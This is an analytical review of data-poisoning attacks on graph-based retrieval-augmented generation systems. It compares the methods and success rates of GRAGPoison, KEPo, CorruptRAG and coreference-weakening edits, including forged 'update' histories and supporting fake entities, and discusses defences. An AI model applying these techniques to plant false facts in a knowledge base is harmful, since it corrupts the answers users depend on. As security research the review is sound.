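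Planting more copies doesn't seem to be the way to restore an attack's success against graphs. Chen and colleagues also tested CorruptRAG, a later attack on flat retrieval, with a single planted passage per question. It matched PoisonedRAG's five passages on flat retrieval, at 79.9%, and beat them in nano-GraphRAG, with 54.1% in local search and 18.7% in global search. Its passages were longer, up to 100 words, which may have given the extracting model more to record.

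### Studies that found higher rates

Two other groups used PoisonedRAG as a baseline for their own attacks and found that it did much better against graph-based systems. Wen and colleagues report an average of 70.4% on Microsoft's GraphRAG, with little variation between their three documents. Park and colleagues report just over 80% on GraphRAG, and 81.5% and 85.9% on HippoRAG 2. He's result on LightRAG was much lower, at 22%.

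| Study | Graph-based system | Success rate | What counted as success | Planted passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | GraphRAG, local search | 58–68% | Any wrong answer | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | nano-GraphRAG | 40% local, 11% global | The attacker's answer, with nothing that conflicts | 5 |
| Wen and colleagues | GraphRAG | 69–72% | The attacker's answer | Not stated |
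| Park and colleagues | GraphRAG | 80–81% | A correct answer turned wrong | Not stated |
| Park and colleagues | HippoRAG 2 | 81–86% | A correct answer turned wrong | Not stated |
| He | LightRAG | 22% | The attacker's value present, the true value absent, no refusal | 5 |

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested flat retrieval, so a rate of 70% or 80% could be a drop from something higher. Their results are compatible with some dampening but cast doubt on how large it is.

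Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of success. In He's tests, disruption was more than twice as common as strict success. If the same ratio held for HippoRAG 2, it would more than account for the gap between Chen and colleagues' 45.6% and Park and colleagues' rates. Liang and colleagues' figures can't be used to check this, because their PoisonedRAG scores are the same under both definitions.

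Wen and colleagues' 70.4% needs another explanation, since they counted only the attacker's chosen answer as a success. The most likely one is that their collections were small. Each was a single document, the shortest about 40,000 words long, with 20 to 30 questions. If they planted five passages of about 45 words for every question at once, that document would have grown by 11% to 17%. Each run of Zou and colleagues' smallest test added 50 short texts to 2.7 million. Wen and colleagues' graph of *The Little Prince* had only 104 entities before any attack, so a planted entity had few rivals. Size can matter in flat retrieval as well. In a reproduction of PoisonedRAG cited by He, success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Wen and colleagues also asked so few questions that a single answer moves their rate for a document by three to five points.

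The number of planted copies might explain Park and colleagues' high rates, but that number is hard to work out from their paper. They report that PoisonedRAG affected 1.36 questions per modification on GraphRAG with the HotpotQA questions. With five separate texts per question, the ratio could not exceed 0.2 if each text counted as one modification and affected only its own question. They may have planted far fewer texts, or counted something other than texts as modifications.

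Using the simplified nano-GraphRAG instead of the full GraphRAG does not seem to matter much in local search, where Liang and colleagues' results for the two were within about three points of each other. It might matter in global search, but only Chen and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG there on either version. Their 10.7% comes from one program that reads only the top-ranked summaries, and their questions were mostly about specific facts, for which people would normally use local search.

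### More evidence in the prompt

Another, simpler explanation for the drop is that graph-based systems often give the model more evidence, so the true answer is more likely to be in the prompt along with the false one. Liang and colleagues list a retrieval limit of 3 for flat retrieval and 60 for LightRAG, presumably the number of items each one fetches. Five planted passages could fill all the places in the flat prompt, as they nearly did in Zou and colleagues' tests, but not in LightRAG's.

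In He's experiments, raising the number of planted passages from one to five increased the sources cited in each answer from about 4.5 to 12. The planted share grew from 22% to 42%, but the number of genuine sources also doubled, from about 3.5 to 7. Strict success rose from 11–16% to 22–27%. Since the answers had cited the planted passage even when there was only one, He concluded that the extra success did not come from better retrieval. The prompt contained both the true value and the false one, and more copies of the false value made the model more likely to choose it.

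Liang and colleagues did not test a flat retriever with a longer prompt, which would have shown how much of the protection comes from the graph itself. When they switched off the graph in LightRAG, leaving ordinary passage retrieval on the same index, the planted passages remained effective.

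## False relations that many questions share

An attacker who can only add documents can still target the graph. In GRAGPoison, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed for GraphRAG, the attacker plants a false version of a relation that several questions depend on, rather than a false answer to each question. The attacker then adds more false relations around it so that local search ranks it highly. In the Varlo archive, naming the wrong designer for the bridge could spoil the answers to both question A, on where the designer studied, and question B, on what else the designer built.

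### Finding the links behind the questions

The attacker starts with a list of target questions and usually cannot see the graph. A language model breaks each question into steps and infers the entities and relations that each step needs. For question A, the steps are to find the designer of the Varlo Bridge and then where that person studied. The model also matches steps across questions, so that "the bridge's designer" and "the engineer behind the Varlo Bridge" count as the same link.

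The attacker can see that questions A and B share a link without knowing that it leads to Ana Reyl. Knowing her name helps later, because the planted text denies the true relation as well as stating the false one. Liang and colleagues used public information, such as Wikipedia pages and a catalogue of hacking techniques, so GPT-4o could probably work out many of the missing names from its training. It could not do that for a private archive. An attacker who can question the system could ask who designed the bridge, but without that access the attack would probably work less well on private collections than in these tests.

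### Choosing as few links as possible

A two-hop answer fails if either of its links is false, so poisoning one link per question should be enough. A relation covers a question if the question needs it, and the attacker wants the smallest set of relations that covers every target question. This is the set cover problem, and no known fast method always finds the smallest set. Liang and colleagues use a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the relation that covers the most uncovered questions, until none are left.

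Suppose the archive also records that a firm called Merrow Works employed Reyl and that the firm was in the town of Sarn. The attacker has three more questions. Question C asks which firm employed the bridge's designer, D asks which town Ana Reyl's employer was in, and E asks which river runs through the town where Merrow Works was. Three links serve more than one question:

| Link | Questions that need it |
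|---|---|
| 1. Varlo Bridge, designed by, Ana Reyl | A, B, C |
| 2. Ana Reyl, employed by, Merrow Works | C, D |
| 3. Merrow Works, located in, Sarn | D, E |

The attacker picks link 1 because it covers three questions, which leaves D and E. Link 2 would add only D, since link 1 already covers C, but link 3 would add both, so the attacker picks link 3 and stops. The two false relations cover five questions, an average reach of 2.5. No single link covers all five, so two is the minimum.

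The greedy rule can pick more links than necessary. If no link serves more than m questions, it picks at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum, which is just under three times for m = 10. Liang and colleagues call this the best approximation a fast algorithm can achieve, which is true of set cover in general, assuming P ≠ NP. Two-hop questions are easier because each depends on exactly two links, so an attacker who repeatedly takes an uncovered question and poisons both its links never uses more than twice the minimum. The difference hardly matters in practice, because standard optimisation software can usually solve a problem with a few hundred questions exactly.

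### Adding the competing relation

For each chosen link, the attacker plants a competing relation that leads to a different entity of the same type. In the Varlo archive, this could be (Varlo Bridge, designed by, Ivo Brell), where Brell is an invented engineer. The substitute should resemble the original entity. When Liang and colleagues removed the step that looks for a similar entity, the attack's success rate fell by 5.2 percentage points on average and by 7.4 on the geographical questions.

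The false relation does most harm if local search selects Brell as one of the entities closest to the question. Brell's description comes from the planted text, so the attacker can make it resemble the question. Ideally, the text d would maximise the total similarity to all the questions that use the link:

d* = argmax over d of Σ sim(emb(x), emb(d)), summed over the questions x that need the link

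Here emb is the embedding and sim is usually the cosine. If the attacker copied the questions into the text, as PoisonedRAG does, the text would get longer with every question that shares the link. Liang and colleagues instead keep the wording of the true relation and change only the entity. Questions A and B both mention the Varlo Bridge and its designer, so a sentence about who designed the bridge should resemble both.

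The graph then contains two "designed by" relations. The model may detect a bare contradiction, so the planted text presents Brell as an update to the record.

The attacker writes three versions of this text, since the extracting model may miss the relation in any one of them. Using three versions instead of one raised success substantially on all four question sets, and adding more raised it little. The attacker also spreads the texts across different chunks, because several versions in the same chunk give the model only one chance to extract the relation. Without this spreading, success fell by 4.2 points on average. Planting additional copies of the same texts made almost no difference, which is expected because the ranking ignores how often a relation recurs.

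### Raising its rank with supporting relations

The competing relation may still rank below the true one after it is added. Before the attack, the bridge and Reyl have three links each. The competing relation gives the bridge a fourth link and Brell his first, so its combined degree is 5, against 7 for the true relation. The true designer therefore still ranks higher if local search has selected both people.

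The attacker fixes this by adding supporting entities, each linked to both Brell and the bridge. Each one adds two to the false relation's combined degree but only one to the true relation's, because Reyl's degree doesn't change. With k supporting entities, the totals are 5 + 2k for the false relation and 7 + k for the true one.

| Supporting entities | False relation | True relation |
|---|---|---|
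| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 |

Both relations start at the bridge, so its links cancel out, and the false relation ranks higher whenever Brell has more links than Reyl. Five supporting entities give him six links to Reyl's three, but five would be far too few if the archive documented forty of her buildings. In Liang and colleagues' graphs, the average entity had between 0.4 and 1.5 links, so a false entity with six would have outranked most true ones. Larger and denser graphs might require many more supporting relations.

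The supporting entities can also keep the true one from being selected. Liang and colleagues set local search to select only five entities and gave it 3,000 tokens of context, a quarter of the software's default. The texts about the supporting entities also mention the bridge, so their descriptions resemble the question. If local search selected the bridge, Brell and three supporting entities, it would leave out Reyl, and the true relation would fall into the lower-ranked group of relations with only one end selected. If Brell were left out instead, his relation would still rank high in that group under the ranking that Bertelsmann describes, because he has links to all the supporting entities.

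The attack probably skews community summaries in the same direction. After the attack, six of the bridge's nine links lead to Brell or the supporting entities, so the clustering algorithm would probably put the bridge in a community with them. That community would contain most of the selected entities and rank highly. Its summary, written from mostly false relations, could then go into the prompt too.

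Liang and colleagues varied the number of supporting relations per competing relation. Going from none to three raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points, and going from five to ten added only about one. With five, the attack succeeded on 81% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set. The competing relation alone must therefore have succeeded on less than 60%, and on some sets perhaps only 20% or 30%. That is no better than PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on 58% to 68% against the same system, so the supporting relations seem to account for nearly all of GRAGPoison's advantage.

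It is less clear that the extra links explain why the supporting relations work. Each supporting text also repeats the false claim that Brell designed the bridge, and half of the prompt consists of original text chunks, so adding supporting texts gives the model more passages that contain the claim. The test with additional copies suggests that repetition alone does little, but the attack was already succeeding on most questions before the copies were added. Planting the same amount of text without the extra links would separate the two effects.

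### How often the attack succeeds

Liang and colleagues used four sets of about 300 questions. GPT-4o-mini was the system's language model, and GPT-4o wrote the poison. The geographical documents are Wikipedia pages on places from continents to landmarks. The medical documents are template sentences generated from Hetionet, a public graph of diseases, symptoms and medicines. The cyber-security documents come from the ATT&CK catalogue, which lists the malware, countermeasures and detection methods for each attack technique. The fourth set comes from MuSiQue, an existing benchmark. The questions written for the other three sets each name the start of a two-hop path and ask for its end, without mentioning the entity in the middle.

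| Questions | Any wrong answer | False relation appears in the reasoning | Questions per poisoned relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 89.2% | 91.9% | 3.4 |
| Geographical | 76.1% | 81.1% | 3.4 |
| Medical | 75.8% | 82.3% | 3.2 |
| Cyber-security | 96.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |

GRAGPoison succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG on every set, by 17 to 32 points. The false relation appeared in the system's reasoning about as often as the answer was wrong, or slightly more often. This suggests that when the attack failed, the false relation had usually not reached the answer. Sometimes it appeared and the answer was still right, which could happen if the response mentioned both the true and false relations or if the false path led to the same answer as the true one.

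The attacker benefits when any wrong answer counts as a success. After the attack, a system answering question A might look for where Ivo Brell studied and find nothing, because the archive has no such fact. It could then pick a city from one of the supporting texts or say that it does not know, and both responses would be wrong. To get a chosen answer, the attacker makes that answer a supporting entity. For example, linking Brell to Ghent completes a false path from the bridge through Brell to Ghent. In a test of this version, success rates were 89.2% on MuSiQue, 74.5% on the geographical questions, 73.8% on the medical ones and 95.0% on the cyber-security ones, nearly as high as before.

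The attack depends partly on how well the attacker's model understands the questions. When the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B wrote the poison, the success rate fell to 58.7% on the geographical questions and 79.7% on MuSiQue, but barely changed on the cyber-security set. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to errors in identifying the entities and relations. Such errors harm the attack more when questions share a link, because a mistake about the bridge's designer would waste the text meant for questions A, B and C.

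Giving the attacker the relevant part of the graph removes this guesswork. With GPT-4o, it raised the success rate by two to eight points, to 91.1% on MuSiQue, 81.1% on the geographical questions, 83.5% on the medical ones and 98.2% on the cyber-security ones. With Llama, however, the success rate on the cyber-security set was lower with the graph (92.0%) than without it (96.9%). Liang and colleagues ran most of their later tests, including the one on supporting relations, with an attacker who knew the graph, so those results show how well the attack works when the attacker makes no mistakes about the links.

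Chen and colleagues measured lower success rates for GRAGPoison, 53.8% in nano-GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% in its global search, but they counted an attack as successful only when the system gave the attacker's own answer.

### How much text sharing saves

The abstract of Liang and colleagues' paper says that GRAGPoison needs less than 68% of the poison text, which the introduction misstates as 68% less. When GPT-4o writes the poison, the abstract's figure holds for only one question set:

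| Questions | GRAGPoison, tokens per question | PoisonedRAG, tokens per question | GRAGPoison's share | Share with Llama writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 122.3 | 148.3 | 82% | 63% |
| Geographical | 104.7 | 154.2 | 68% | 42% |
| Medical | 133.0 | 164.8 | 81% | 45% |
| Cyber-security | 116.5 | 138.4 | 84% | 56% |

The 68% is the geographical figure, the best of the four with GPT-4o. The shares are lower with Llama, but the attacks also mostly succeeded less often. The saving looks larger per successfully attacked question, because GRAGPoison succeeded on more questions than PoisonedRAG. Measured that way, with GPT-4o, it used 53% to 63% as much text.

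Sharing false relations across questions saves little text when the attacker wants particular answers. Two questions can share a false designer, but each needs its own false relation leading to the chosen answer, so the text grows with the number of questions. For chosen answers, GRAGPoison used 12% to 13% more text than PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue and the geographical questions, and 5% to 7% less on the other two sets.

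The reported reach may also be too high. Each poisoned relation comes with three versions of the false claim and five supporting texts, and Liang and colleagues say they limited every text to 30 tokens, so a relation should use at most 240 tokens. But multiplying the tokens per question by the reach gives between 268 and 426 tokens per relation. They may not have enforced the limit, since their instructions to the writing model ask for about 50 words per text. Or they may have counted a question with two poisoned links towards the reach of both, in which case each relation would have served only about two questions that no other relation covered.

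Assuming the reported reach is accurate, GRAGPoison would need two to three times as much text as PoisonedRAG if each relation served only one question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in text depends on the target questions sharing relations.

Their questions probably overlap more than those in an ordinary collection would. They built the medical and cyber-security documents around a random selection of diseases and attack techniques, so many two-hop questions have to pass through the same few entities. In He's tests on building guidance, only 60 of the 143 questions open to this attack shared an entity with another target, and the results were too uncertain to show whether sharing helped the attack. An attacker who can choose the targets has an easier task, because questions about one well-known bridge will share more links than a random sample from the archive.

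A shared link should also affect questions that the attacker never listed. If the archive names Brell as the designer, someone who asks when the bridge's designer was born will get a wrong answer. Yet Liang and colleagues found no change in the answers to randomly chosen questions outside the target list. That is surprising if questions share links as often as the reported reach suggests, unless the target list included nearly every question that used a poisoned link. An attacker on a live system could not list every such question, so one false designer would probably do more harm than the measured reach suggests, and more people could notice it.

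## False claims presented as newer facts

A competing relation can rank high and still fail, because local search often retrieves the true relation too, and the two contradict each other. In GRAGPoison, Liang and colleagues therefore present the false relation as an update to the true one.

Supersession is the claim that an older fact was true and has since changed. It lets a false claim avoid contradicting older documents, because each statement can be true for its own period. For example, a toll of two crowns and a toll of three crowns don't conflict if the toll was raised in between. A bridge's designer can't change, so the attacker has to claim that the record was corrected, perhaps because someone found the original drawings. In both cases the planted text explains why older documents disagree with it, which gives the model less reason to count them as evidence against it.

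The same wording could mislead a system that sorts conflicts by cause. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a scheme that separates conflicts caused by outdated information from those caused by misinformation. A false claim with a believable account of how a fact changed is misinformation, but it looks like an update to outdated information, and the sensible response to outdated information is to trust the newer source.

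### Dates after the training data ends

Liang and colleagues date the supposed change after the answering model's training data ends, so the model can't check it against what it learned in training. The change's absence from that data isn't evidence against it either, because a real change from that date would also be absent.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how models treat false passages about events before and after that date. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write a passage asserting a false answer to each of 3,629 questions about news events, then gave models the questions with the passages. They told the models to use their own knowledge as well and to give the answer they believed correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 42.7% of the questions about earlier events and 92.0% of those about later ones. For o4-mini, also from OpenAI, the figures were 33.9% and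 80.5%. The other three models tested on both sets already gave the false answer to about 80% of the questions about earlier events, so their rates rose less.

On questions about later events, GPT-5.1 accepted false passages about as readily as true ones, and the true passages led it to the correct answer 86.9% of the time. A warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading helped little, lowering o4-mini's rate of accepting false passages from 82.3% to 75.2% on half of the later questions.

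Lai and Huang showed the models one passage at a time, without a true passage beside it. Their later questions also had no older answer for a model to remember, whereas a supersession story usually replaces a fact the model may know. The increase from 42.7% to 92.0% therefore probably overstates how much a late date helps an attacker who wants to change a well-known fact.

Models can also reject some invented events as implausible without knowing the news. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged false claims about events after its training data. For 122 of the 240 claims in the main evaluation, it had named general knowledge as the basis for its verdict, such as that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. For 108, it had reported no reliable basis. Such general knowledge does not help a model detect a false claim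 that replaces one engineer with another.

A late date may also sway a model that simply prefers newer text. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to search results and had seven models rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with later dates up, but the effect was modest. The average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, in a set of dates spanning a century. In GraphRAG, this preference could matter when a model condenses descriptions during indexing or writes the answer. Liang and colleagues suggest that time order also helps the false entity at retrieval, but local search does not use dates to select entities and relations.

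### Which parts of the story matter

The planted text in GRAGPoison contains a time order (the false relation began after the true one), an explicit negation (the true relation no longer holds) and an explanation (a reason for the change). Liang and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured the drop in success rate in percentage points.

| Questions | Success with all parts | Without time order | Without explanation | Without negation |
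|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 91.1% | −19.4 | −5.6 | −7.5 |
| Geographical | 81.1% | −15.8 | −6.4 | −8.5 |
| Medical | 83.5% | −4.9 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Cyber-security | 98.2% | −32.9 | −23.5 | −1.1 |
| Average | 88.5% | −18.3 | −11.6 | −7.0 |

(Their discussion attributes the 23.5-point fall to the medical questions, but their table gives it for the cyber-security ones.)

Time order mattered most on average, though least on the medical questions. Liang and colleagues attribute this effect to the date falling after the model's training data, but they did not test an earlier date that would also have put the two facts in order, so the results support the value of a time order but don't show why it works.

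The three parts also overlap, so each test left much of the supersession story in place. A statement that the archive no longer credits Reyl implies a time order even without a date, and a story about newly found drawings implies both a change and a denial. Liang and colleagues report no result with all three parts removed. The story may matter more to an attacker who wants one particular answer, since these tests counted any wrong answer as a success.

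Negation should matter most for relations that can have several values at once. A firm can employ many engineers, so a planted statement that Merrow Works employed Brell does not contradict the one about Reyl. The medical results fit this idea, since a disease has many symptoms, but the cyber-security results do not, even though a piece of malware can also use many techniques.

Presenting a false claim as a newer fact also works against retrieval systems that don't use a graph. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses text that describes the true answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. ToxicRAG, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), adds invented events that explain the change and a list of authorities that supposedly accept it. With one planted document per question, ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions,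 depending on the question set and the model, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on 22% to 46%.

ToxicRAG's advantage does not seem to come from retrieval. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 47% of questions under ToxicRAG and 90% under PoisonedRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more. This evidence is limited because Lu and colleagues used small models and indexed fewer than 130 genuine passages for Natural Questions, and the planted documents differed in length.

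### KEPo's forged histories

Chen and colleagues designed KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), an attack that presents false claims as updates to the facts in graphs built from text. For each question, the attacker plants a short history that leads from the true answer to the false one.

The attacker first asks the system the question and keeps its answer, which is normally correct. A language model dates that answer, guessing if the text gives no date. It then presents the false answer as a recent finding from an authoritative-sounding source, dated to the time of the attack. It also writes a connecting passage that presents the true answer as past knowledge and suggests that it is now out of date, and invents an earlier state of affairs and how it led to the true answer. The attacker arranges all this material by date, so that the false answer comes last.

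For question A, the history might begin with how engineers of the period trained and acknowledge that Reyl's biography places her in Porto. It might then mention a review of student registers and end with the finding that she studied in Ghent. Because the text names Reyl, the extracting model could link Ghent to her existing node instead of to the bridge. In Chen and colleagues' medical example, the history acknowledges that MRI and colonoscopy have been standard for rectal cancer, then ends with an invented 2024 report that favours PET scans and genetic profiling.

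Citing an invented report may itself make a false claim more convincing to a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements about fictional people, places and things, attributed to fictional sources. All the models preferred a statement with a named source to one without, and 11 of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals. An attacker may therefore not need to name a real institution.

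### The perplexity argument

Chen and colleagues argue that a forged history fits the graph better than a bare false claim because it is less surprising. They define surprise as conditional perplexity:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability that a language model gives to text Y after text X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time. Let f be the true fact, f* the false one and L the path between them. The argument runs as follows:

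1. A bare false claim contradicts the true fact, so p(f* | f) is low and its perplexity is high.
2. With the path included, p(L, f* | f) = p(L | f) × p(f* | L, f).
3. After the path, the false fact is the natural continuation, so p(f* | L, f) is close to 1 and drops out.
4. The path is about as long as the false fact. If each has n tokens, the text has 2n.
5. The path is more predictable than the bare claim, so p(L | f) > p(f* | f).
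6. Therefore p(L | f)^(−1/2n) < p(f* | f)^(−1/2n) < p(f* | f)^(−1/n), and the history has lower perplexity than the bare claim.

They reason similarly about the invented earlier events and conclude that the whole history integrates better into the graph and ranks higher in retrieval.

The product in the second step follows a standard rule of probability, but the claim that the false fact becomes nearly certain can't be literally true. Chen and colleagues ask for a false fact of about 40 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Even if the model gave each token a 90% chance, the probability of the whole fact would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The false fact could be nearly certain if the path had already revealed it, but then the path would contain the surprising claim and would be hard to call predictable.

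The last inequality holds for any improbable claim. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so adding predictable text lowers it even if the false claim remains as surprising as before. Suppose the claim about Ghent has a perplexity of 20. If the attacker puts an equally long path with a perplexity of 5 in front of it, and the claim stays at 20, the whole text has a perplexity of √(20 × 5) = 10. The planted history also restates the true fact, which lowers the average further because a model can easily predict a repetition.

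A forged history may well have lower perplexity than a bare claim, but Chen and colleagues did not measure it for either. They also assume, without testing, that lower perplexity causes better integration and retrieval. GraphRAG does not calculate perplexity when it merges, clusters or ranks entities. A simpler explanation is that the history names the true entities and so attaches the false claim to them. Comparing smooth and awkward texts that name the same entities would distinguish between the two explanations.

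On LightRAG with the medical questions, KEPo's planted text appeared in the top ten results for 69.1% of questions in local search and 78.2% in global search, and ranked first for about 5% in each. Chen and colleagues give no such figures for other attacks, so there is no evidence that KEPo's text ranks higher than the text those attacks plant.

### How often KEPo works

Chen and colleagues used MuSiQue and two datasets from GraphRAG-Bench, one on little-known pre-twentieth-century novels and one on cancer guidelines. "GraphRAG" here means nano-GraphRAG. The table gives average success rates and includes CorruptRAG for comparison because it came second to KEPo in every row.

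| System | KEPo, separate histories | KEPo, linked histories | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 72.2% | 73.1% | 54.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 31.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 65.3% | 67.0% | 57.8% |
| LightRAG, global search | 50.3% | 52.1% | 42.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.7% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

The 33.1% for GraphRAG's global search is an average of rates that differ widely by dataset. With linked histories, KEPo succeeded on 43.9% of the questions about novels and 44.8% of the medical ones, but only 10.7% of the MuSiQue questions, about the same as CorruptRAG. Chen and colleagues attribute the generally low rates to the small amount of planted text, which can't dominate a community's relevance to a question. That doesn't explain why the MuSiQue rate is so much lower. MuSiQue questions ask for specific facts, and community summaries may leave out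 both the true and the false answers. In LightRAG, whose global search matches relations, KEPo reached 59.2% on the MuSiQue questions.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the history, using LightRAG and the questions about novels:

| Planted text | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| No path from the earlier events to the true answer | 45.4% | 38.7% |
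| No path from the true answer to the false one | 46.5% | 33.2% |
| Neither path | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 36.8% | 28.8% |

Without the paths, KEPo did no better than PoisonedRAG. In local search, the path from the earlier events to the true answer mattered about as much as the path to the false one, although it does nothing to suggest that the true answer is out of date. Length could explain this, because each path is 20 to 30 words long and removing one leaves a text short enough for length to matter. In a separate test on GraphRAG, success rose quickly with length, slowed at around 100 words and hardly improved after 120. CorruptRAG, which uses about 100 words and claims that the answer has changed without forging a history, reached 58.7% in local search and 47.4% in global search on the same system and questions as KEPo. The full history did three to five points better than this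 plain claim on that system, and much better on GraphRAG.

The choice of model made less difference. When the small Qwen3-14B wrote the histories instead of GPT-4o, success on LightRAG fell by about two or three points in local search and by up to nine in global search. Chen and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1-8B as answering models, and the success rates on each question set stayed within five points of each other. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the tests do not cover the strongest current models.

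### Linking the histories together

An attacker with several target questions can connect the forged histories, hoping that a larger false community will rank higher. KEPo pairs the false answers whose embeddings are most similar. In the small graph extracted from each history, it finds the entity with the highest degree centrality (its number of links divided by the number of other entities). A language model then writes false relations between these central entities. For example, if another history claims that Brell studied in Antwerp, the attacker could add an invented exchange programme between the schools in Ghent and Antwerp.

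Linking raised the average success rate by only one or two points on every system. The gain was 1.4 points in GraphRAG's global search, where a larger community should have helped most because nano-GraphRAG uses only the highest-ranked communities. Chen and colleagues do not report community sizes, so it is unclear whether the links failed to merge the communities or size matters less than they argue. For GraphRAG on the questions about novels, success improved more slowly beyond five linked histories and fell slightly at eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the additional histories had less in common, so they supported each other less.

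### When the update is real

Suppose someone does find the original drawings of the Varlo Bridge, they show that Brell designed it, and the archive adds one page reporting the discovery. The extracting model could produce the same relation, date and explanation from this page as from the attacker's text, so the wording would not distinguish a true update from a false one.

A real correction also has to compete with many older documents. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Graphs built from text reduce this problem by merging repeated claims, which makes it easier for a single new relation to compete with an old one but helps forged updates as much as real ones.

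When claims conflict, some systems use the newest. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes MemStrata, a memory system from Yadav's company that retires a stored fact when a newer statement gives a different object for the same subject and relation. In tests on software facts that had changed, such as configuration values, flat retrieval returned the old value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, and MemStrata 0% to 3%. Every change in those tests was genuine. Under MemStrata's rule, an attacker could remove Reyl from the evidence by planting one clear sentence naming Brell, without supporting relations or a cover story.

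Making systems more sceptical of updates risks making them reject true ones, which many already handle badly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a test of fact updating on which two deployed memory systems, Mem0 and Zep, scored 18.0 and 7.0. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) reports that including several versions of a fact in the prompt can mislead a model, even when each was once true.

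A more selective rule could accept updates only for relations that can change. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) draws this distinction for a different purpose, to keep sorting by recency from pushing permanent facts, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, down the ranking. The rule would block the false claim about Brell, but also the real discovery. It would not protect medical guidance, software versions or building rules, which change often. He's tests on building guidance used forged amendments to rules like these.

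Recording when each claim arrived is more useful. Graphiti, a graph memory described in *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), stores both the time of an event and the time the system recorded it. An attacker who adds a document can write any date into the text but can't normally change the recording time, so an operator who discovers the forgery can find and remove whatever arrived with it. Until then, a forged update and a real one both look recent. Waiting for a second independent source would stop many forgeries but also delay many genuine updates. Some facts have no second source. When a regulator amends a rule, for example, the amendment itself is the only evidence.

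## Small edits that break or redirect the graph's links

A forged update has to compete with older documents that still give the true answer. An attacker who can edit those documents can instead remove the true answer, or leave the facts in place and break the connections between them. Wen and colleagues designed an attack of each kind for GraphRAG, and neither adds a document. *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also adds none, but goes further by swapping names throughout a collection.

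### Missing links, split entities and false links

Question A, on where the designer of the Varlo Bridge studied, depends on a biography that names Ana Reyl and later says that she studied in Porto. Changing a word or two in that later sentence can damage the graph in several ways. If the new wording has no clear subject, the extracting model may not record the link to Porto. If the pronoun becomes a phrase such as "the young engineer", the model may create a second node for Reyl. If the biography also mentions Reyl's sister, the model may falsely link the sister to Porto. The attacker can also create a false link directly by changing Porto to Ghent.

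| Damage | What the graph holds | Likely answer to question A | Number of entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing link | The bridge leads to Reyl, who has no link to a city | None, or Porto if the model reads the biography itself | The same or lower |
| Split entity | The bridge leads to Reyl, and Porto belongs to a second node | None, or Porto if the model reads the biography itself | Higher |
| False link to Ghent | The bridge leads to Reyl, who leads to Ghent | Ghent | About the same |

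The first two kinds of damage should do less harm in local search, because half of its prompt is source text. A model that reads the biography can usually work out who "the young engineer" is. But it can't recover the name Porto if the attacker has replaced it in the text, because the passage and the graph then both contain the false answer.

### Weakening pronouns and names

The universal attack by Wen and colleagues is designed to break as many connections as possible without targeting a particular question. For each chunk, GPT-4o finds the coreference chains, the sets of names, pronouns and descriptions that refer to the same thing. It then writes several versions of the chunk that weaken these chains, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vague noun phrase or altering the form of a name. Each version must read fluently, keep the local meaning and stay within a few edits of the original.

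The attacker cannot see the graph, so the method estimates the damage from the chunk alone. It extracts entities and relations from the original and from each version, and scores the version by

I = α·S_entity + β·S_relation + γ·(1 − S_vec)

S_entity and S_relation measure how many entities and relations appear in only one of the two extractions. S_vec is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the highest-scoring version replaces the original chunk.

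As written, the formula for the score favours versions further in meaning from the original, since 1 − S_vec grows as the texts become less similar. Wen and colleagues, however, say that the score favours closer versions. The limit on the number of edits presumably keeps the changes small.

Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. For comparison, Wen and colleagues tried an older kind of attack that replaces words with synonyms and ignores what refers to what. Under that attack, accuracy was 85% on both systems.

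The published share of altered text, 60 words out of 134,072, is probably too low because the total seems to count characters instead of words. Wen and colleagues give the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, but the book has roughly 17,000 words in English, and 94,496 is about its length in characters. The method also picks a rewrite for every chunk. At GraphRAG's usual 1,200 tokens per chunk, 134,072 words would fill around 150 chunks, too many for 60 changed words to cover. The same number of characters would fill fewer than 30 chunks, with about two changed words in each. The attack would then have changed about 0.25% of the words, which is still very little, instead of the published 0.045%.

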